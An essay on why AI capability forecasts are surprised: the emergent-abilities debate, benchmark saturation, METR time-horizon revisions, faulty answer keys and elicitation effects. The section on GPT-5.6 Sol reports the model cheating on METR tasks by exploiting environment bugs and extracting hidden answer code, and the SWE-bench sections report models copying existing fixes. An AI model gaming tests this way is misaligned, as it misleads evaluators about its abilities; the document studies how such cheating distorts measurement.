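Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, whose models they could query. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly.

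The next test kept the exact-match rule but used more questions. Every model in the family now scored above chance, including those that had appeared unable to do the task. Scores also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. This is better evidence than the change of measure alone, because it shows that the smaller models were already getting some answers completely right.

For BIG-Bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed any sign of emergence. Two all-or-nothing measures, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers use each measure. If most tasks use those two, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

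Some apparent jumps will also arise by chance, because there are so many possible comparisons. By one count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with around 40 measures per task and ten model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, so it can change before the model's top choice does.

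Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

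These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in public. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes him as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

### When only a perfect answer counts

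Wei and colleagues had already found part of this effect in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, small models' cross-entropy loss improved while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. The two sides therefore agreed that an all-or-nothing score can hide progress, but disagreed about how much that matters.

A common reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use to the person asking.

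Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as the jumps approach a metre. Many reasoning tasks have a similar threshold because one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. According to the post, people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so they may have no finer measure of progress to track.

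This reply is right about usefulness, since a program that compiles only when every line is correct does become useful quite suddenly. But the change may still have been foreseeable. If the accuracy of single steps was rising steadily and someone could have measured it, the sudden success came from a gain that nobody had measured. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the sharp one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

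### Jumps that remain under finer measures

Other replies dispute that finer measures remove the jumps. When Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. But those measures included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences a model's text shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly, so a jump in either score doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped.

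Cross-entropy loss is a better check. On one of the tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size, and Wei considers the bend hard to predict. He also cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. An exact-match rule can't explain that pattern, because if accuracy on each token rises steadily and the errors are independent, the exact-match score must rise too.

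Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made the most detailed case for real thresholds. They compared models by average loss on the training text instead of by size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave every copy 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

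On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

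Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with finer measures. The probability the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, so scoring by accuracy hadn't created the flat part of the curve.

The Brier score, by contrast, improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this was not learning, and a simple example shows why. For a multiple-choice question, this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, and lower is better. Imagine two models that know nothing about a four-option question:

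| Model | Probabilities it gives | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident guesser | 70% to one option at random, 10% to each of the others | 25% | 1.02 |
| Cautious guesser | 25% to each option | 25% | 0.75 |

The second model has a much better Brier score only because it is less sure of its guesses. An improving Brier score is therefore evidence of knowledge only once it is better than 0.75.

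The same objection may apply to the LaMDA test. Wei and colleagues examined three multiple-choice tasks with LaMDA models and found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, and that the loss fell for both correct and incorrect options. The two losses diverged only at a certain model size, when accuracy also rose substantially. A smooth curve for LaMDA could therefore partly reflect better-calibrated guessing rather than growing ability.

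The evidence from Du and colleagues is strong for the two exams and weaker for the mathematics problems, which they didn't rescore. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so it marks a change in slope more than a sudden step. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer can't use it as a warning level. Their result also doesn't make the threshold predictable, because the models with higher losses had flat scores that gave no sign of where the rise would begin.

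### Variation between training runs

A third explanation involves luck in training, which starts from random values and presents the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models at each size on addition, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Progress could therefore look sudden or smooth depending on which seeds were plotted.

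Suppose 20% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 80% learn it at a larger one. The average rises steadily if there are enough sizes in between, but a developer who trains one model at each of the two sizes has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The jump between the two models is real, and a finer score may not remove it. But it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because a second run at the smaller size might have succeeded.

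The experiment used a simple artificial task, and nobody has shown that large commercial models vary as much. To check, a developer would have to train several full-size models that differ only in their random seeds, which is very expensive. Published results usually cover only one model of each size, so readers can't use them to separate the effect of size from chance.

### Where the dispute stands

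Reviews from late 2026 treat the question as only partly settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as real, but notes that researchers dispute their suddenness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases. It cites studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

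Many of those transitions occur within a single training run, so they show that a model can learn something abruptly. They are less informative about whether the next, larger model will surprise people, because developers usually compare finished models, and a transition early in training may end long before the model is finished.

The original list of 137 is no longer good evidence of 137 unpredictable jumps, because most of its entries rest on all-or-nothing scores and few model sizes, and nobody has checked each one with a finer measure. But the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval are good evidence that some jumps are real.

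### Rescoring stored answers

The practical test is to take the answers that earlier models gave and score them again with a finer measure. Suppose three successive models answer the same addition problems, all with five-digit answers:

| Model | Exact-match score | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 30% |
| Second | 2% | 45% |
| Third | 33% | 80% |

The second model already got more digits right than the first, but the exact-match scores missed this gain, so the skill seems to appear only with the third model. Part of the apparent leap therefore happened earlier. The third model's gain in correct digits is still more than twice as large as the second's, in percentage points or in log-odds. The scoring rule explains the flat start of the curve but not the faster progress in the last step.

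Several precautions make the test more reliable. As with break dates, investigators should choose the finer measure before seeing the results. They also need to know what a model with no knowledge would score, as the Brier example shows. If exact-match scores are near zero, they should add questions, because a success rate of 0.1% produces only about three correct answers in 3,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears with different subsets of the questions and different prompts.

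The test requires the model's original answers and, for some measures, its probabilities, but developers often publish only final scores. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which produced many of the best-known cases of sudden jumps.

Even if earlier models were improving on the finer measure, a backtest is needed to show that anyone could have predicted when the exact-match score would rise sharply. If earlier models' scores on the finer measure were flat, the cause could be a real threshold, an unlucky training run or a measure that misses the relevant progress. Stored answers also depend on the elicitation used at the time, so rescoring them can't show what a model would have answered with better prompting.

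## When the test changes or breaks

Rescoring old answers works only if the questions were sound and stayed the same, which is often not the case. Testers add and remove questions, some questions have the wrong answer in the answer key, and models sometimes look up a solution instead of working it out. Faults that raise new models' scores create false surprises, while faults that lower scores hide real gains, which may then appear all at once when someone repairs the test.

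### Floors and ceilings

Even on a test with no faults, scores change little near 0% and 100% as models improve. The table shows five imaginary models, each more capable than the one before by the same amount, with scores that follow the kind of curve the ECI uses. In the last column, 16% of the questions are faulty and no model can pass them.

| Model | Sound test | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% |
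| Second | 12% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 42% |
| Fourth | 88% | 74% |
| Fifth | 98% | 82% |

On the sound test, progress looks slow, then very fast, then slow again. The floor effect is stronger on small tests, where a weak model may get every question wrong by bad luck. On the faulty test, scores level off around 80%, and readers may blame the models because scores still seem to have room to rise.

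Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often benchmarks reach a ceiling. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to separate. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

noise = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / noise)²)

The researchers set m to the square root of the number of questions, instead of the usual full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. An index close to 1 means that the gap between the top models is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation.

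That count of 29 depends heavily on the square root. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the top scores run from 90% down to 86%. The index is 0.84 if it uses the square root of the number of questions and 0.02 if it uses the number itself. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the number itself, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count.

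The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high when the top models are all stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A forecaster needs to distinguish it from saturation, because a new kind of model can end stagnation suddenly, while a benchmark at its true ceiling can't record any further gain.

Keeping questions private did not measurably reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much either way.

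### An audit of the public record

Once a test saturates, researchers replace it, and forecasters have to decide whether the old and new scores belong on the same trend line. Fabricio Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* examined how far public evidence supports such decisions. Costa collected records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, including 35 whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download and 27 that are closed. He recorded each release, result or correction as a separate dated event with a source, to keep changes to a test distinct from the scores. The collection has 144 events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections and findings of leaked answers.

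Costa wanted to relate the computing power used to train a system to its time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. All 35 open-weight systems had a training-compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and none of those eight dated from 2026. The gaps follow from what companies choose to disclose, so the seven systems with both figures are not a random sample.

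The results also came from few sources. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's current task suite. That count matches two results for each of the 26 systems, a 50% and an 80% time horizon. METR derives both from a single fitted curve, so the 52 results amount to far fewer than 52 independent checks. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, all 52 results share that error. Costa calculated that the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally sized sources.

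The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa picked the systems by hand, either for the planned analysis of compute and time horizons or because they were historically important, and lists four known systems that are missing. The 73% figure describes this collection and partly reflects the decision to collect METR's results. AI companies may also have much fuller private records.

Another reason time horizons are missing for open-weight systems is that METR changed its test suite. According to the update log on METR's tracker, METR added several such models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, while it was using its earlier suite. Costa counted only results from the current one. With a reliable way to convert the old results, Costa might have had more than seven complete cases.

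### Linking two versions of a test

The conversion requires systems that have taken both versions. Costa used this linking equation:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score) + error

Here g converts scores to a suitable scale. For time horizons, g is the base-2 logarithm, so an increase of one unit means the horizon has doubled. If the slope b is 1, changing the test multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. If b is more than 1, the differences between models are larger on the new test, so the same progress looks faster.

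METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to exploit. For seven systems measured on both suites, Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold difference on the old suite becomes a sixteenfold difference on the new one.

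METR's growth rates changed by about as much as this slope implies. On the old suite, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing that by the slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, and METR's figure on the new suite was 131. Someone comparing the two published rates would see progress speed up by more than a fifth, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The slope doesn't show which mix is better, so the faster rate could be a false surprise, or the old suite could have understated growth.

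The evidence for stretching is also fragile. METR's January table lists old and new horizons for seven models, and a line fitted to them has a slope of about 1.26. The slope falls to about 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4, by far the weakest models in the table. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but that check can't reveal whether the result depends on a pair of systems.

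Seven systems are too few to detect a small change in scale. Costa's interval implies a standard error of about 0.07 for the slope, so the true slope must differ from 1 by about 0.25, or 3.5 standard errors, for a test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time. METR would need about 31 shared systems to detect a difference of 0.10 equally reliably. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of systems, so it would then be about 0.034, and the required difference would be about 2.9 standard errors.

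For another pair of tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, Costa calculated that 23 shared systems would be enough. Both estimates assume the same noise and spread of scores as the existing data. Choosing systems from across the whole range could lower the number.

The slope also depends on the scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it is 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. An analyst could therefore report no stretching or a near doubling from the same twelve scores. Because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

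Finding enough models to run on both versions of a test is hard once older models are withdrawn. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Testers who expect to revise a benchmark should run the new version while the old models are still available.

### A mistake in the curve

In March 2026, about five weeks after changing its tasks, METR corrected an error in how it calculated the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made each model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. The error tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, exaggerating the growth between them.

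The mistake therefore created a small false surprise. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much larger the remaining uncertainty is. Its corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only its private tasks, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

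Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its original failures on a few very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushed the 50% point further out. Many longer tasks would have constrained the other end of the curve, but METR had none over 30 hours. Near a test's ceiling, occasional failures on easy tasks can make a model look more capable, which is another source of false surprise.

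Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the measured horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It probably overestimated the length of the tasks it lists as longest, so the strongest models get too much credit for solving them. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but is very unsure of the figure.

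### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a task without solving it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

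| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an 11.3-hour horizon puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A 270-hour horizon would be the largest jump in METR's series.

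Counting the cheating runs as successes would create a false surprise, because copying an answer doesn't show that a model can do weeks of work. But counting them as failures could hide a real gain, since a model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task without it. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The treatment also depends on detecting the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which people then review.

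METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. That is a sensible judgement about risk, but it isn't evidence that Sol was on trend, because it partly relies on the trend.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

In most of these cases, the fault made new models look better than they were, but errors in an answer key usually make them look worse. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

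A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the errors hid real gains. Tier 4, the hardest part, originally had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If none of those 19 could be passed, a model that solved everything else would have scored 62%. The same model could score up to 100% on the corrected set, so a chart joining the two scores could show a rise of up to 38 percentage points with no change in the model.

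The effect varied by model but was in the expected direction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores "across the board" on the new version and similar rankings. The same newsletter announced that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 88% on Tier 4. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the old version would mix the model's improvement with the effect of changing the test, so isolating the model's improvement requires scores on the same version.

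The errors also affect how to interpret AI Digest's 2025 survey. Its median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but the models probably knew more mathematics than their score indicated.

Scores on FrontierMath could also be inflated, because OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI withholds the rest to check whether a model has benefited from that access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI withheld 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). Eight solutions are too few to rule out a small advantage, but leaked answers would normally produce a higher success rate on the problems OpenAI had.

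### Two audits of SWE-bench

Wrong grading and leaked answers can occur in the same benchmark, and their effects on the score can partly cancel. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's repair to a program passes only if it satisfies hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked why progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

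OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many hidden tests could be passed only with a particular implementation, such as one that used a function name missing from the instructions. Others checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

Of the 500 problems, 82 (16%) are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88%, which would require passing at least 22 of the faulty problems. The forecast looked seven points too optimistic, but the faulty problems may account for much of that gap.

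The ceiling also changes the apparent rate of progress. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the maximum score is 100%, but 1.25 if the maximum is 83.6%. If the lower maximum is right, the slowdown came from the test's ceiling, and the real gain was larger than the scores suggest.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the whole six-month rise. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from a project's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, and all three could reproduce some original repairs or problem descriptions word for word. Such leaks create false surprises, and nobody has measured how far they offset the faulty grading, so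 the six-point rise is poor evidence of either rapid or slow progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before the recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers had judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%. An independent audit described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable.

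Most of the faults lower models' scores, because the tests are too strict or the instructions leave out something essential. But some tests are too lenient and pass incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. A model that passed every sound task and every leniently graded one would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the AI-assisted review's. The best model scored 80.3%, so unless the reviewers were too severe, it must have guessed or found some requirements that were missing from the instructions.

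According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a secondary source, the coding tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful runs. After Cursor blocked the edit histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

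The retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it could no longer copy them. Assuming that it solved roughly the same tasks both times, it could do about three quarters of the copied ones without help. Counting every copied solution as a failure would have understated the model's ability by far more than the copying overstated it. Rerunning the test with the answers out of reach is a better remedy than choosing how to score the cheating afterwards.

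## Capabilities present but not drawn out

A test with sound questions can still miss a capability if the tester words the prompt badly, withholds a useful tool or stops the model too soon. When someone later retests the same model with a better method, its score rises although the model hasn't changed. If testers first use the better method on a newer model, readers see one large jump and may credit all of it to the newer model.

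### Step-by-step prompting

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, testers usually asked it for an answer straight away, sometimes after showing it a few solved examples, and it did badly on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that adding the intermediate steps to the solved examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

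Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and just added the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model first wrote out its reasoning, then gave its final answer in response to a second prompt. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without retraining.

Those headline figures come from text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 on MultiArith:

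| Prompt | GPT-3 (2020) | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight solved examples | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 44.3% | 93.0% |

The 2020 model could therefore solve at least 44% of the problems, but it scored below 10% when tested in the usual ways. This gain went unmeasured, though it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

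People had some warning. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell argued that rewriting a prompt can greatly change a model's performance. They showed a prompt that asked the model to split a problem into steps, but didn't measure its effect across different kinds of task, as Kojima and colleagues point out.

The written steps themselves seem to raise scores. When Wei, Wang and colleagues had models print a row of dots before answering, which gave them extra computation but no reasoning, scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

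A poor baseline can make a new method look better than it is. When Kojima's team tested step-by-step prompting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one way of asking for the final answer, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. The apparent gain of 42 points came almost entirely from how they asked for the answer in the baseline test.

### Gains expressed as training compute

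By 2023 there were many such techniques, each tested on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on a common scale:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that would have been needed to reach the improved score without the technique. For example, developers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

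Most of the techniques studied gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about 15 months. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the size of training runs would have missed these gains.

These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers instead of running experiments. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains on others. Fine-tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT produced a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. Finally, the measure gives each technique a value at only one model size. Step-by-step prompting did nothing for small models, so its value at one size doesn't predict its value at another.

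### Larger budgets for each task

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of elicitation directly by testing how scores grow with inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the harness used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. In half of the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right.

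| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
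| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget. This adjustment matters for TerminalBench, where the gain looks negligible mainly because the budget grew by only about a third. All six models were still improving on that benchmark when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores barely moved although the budget grew more than 600-fold.

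The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems, and solving one more adds over eight percentage points. The gains also varied widely between models.

Some of the improvement came from letting models keep guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. A programmer can realistically provide that feedback by running the code, but a doctor asking for a diagnosis can't. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, including one the model later abandoned, so the results are better evidence that models can find a solution than that they can recognise one. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

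Larger budgets can also change how much progress models seem to have made between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while most later ones continued to gain. Newer models also solved harder problems and succeeded more reliably. A low budget therefore tends to hide part of the gap between old and new models, and raising the budget can reveal several generations of progress at once.

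But not every form of extra computation favours newer models. When the researchers split a fixed budget across ten separate attempts instead of using it for one long run, newer models benefited less than older ones on all five benchmarks. The comparison covers only six models, but it suggests that a tester who used many short attempts could find slower progress than a tester who allowed one long attempt.

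Scores on hacking tests may be especially sensitive to token limits. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens, which is 20 times the limit AISI used for its cyber time horizons.

### Two budgets for o3

The best-known jump on ARC-AGI also involved a large budget. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation, so each tenfold increase added about five points. By ARC Prize's revised prices, the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560. Paying a person costs about $5 per task.

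OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with a smaller computing budget and 87.5% with a larger one that allowed more samples. ARC Prize compared these scores with the 5% that GPT-4o had reached earlier in 2024, although OpenAI's o1 had since scored much higher than GPT-4o. The extra samples explain only 11.8 points of the rise from 5% to 87.5%, since o3 had already gained the other 70.7 at the smaller budget. But GPT-4o's 5% did not come from a run with a comparable budget. ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have reached o3's scores with more computation, which is plausible because making earlier models larger had barely raised their scores. Without scores at equal budgets, though, the 70.7 points can't all be attributed to the new model.

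Training on the benchmark may also have helped. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The jump was much larger for language models than for software in general. A simple search through possible programs could have reached up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of inexpensive competition entries scored 81% on a separate private set.

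ARC Prize couldn't repeat the December result with the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. That version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium (ARC Prize, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). It was a different model from the one tested in December, used less computation on each task and had no direct training on ARC-AGI. Plotting both versions as "o3" would wrongly suggest a large drop in ability.

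### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

A change of harness had a larger effect on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than the 172-fold increase in computation had on o3. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026, the day the model's rollout began, that Astra had scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

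ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
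|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so the gain depends on the setting. Scores in the second column are also close to the ceiling, which may hide further differences. Unlike o3's jump from 75.7% to 87.5%, this gain didn't require more money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

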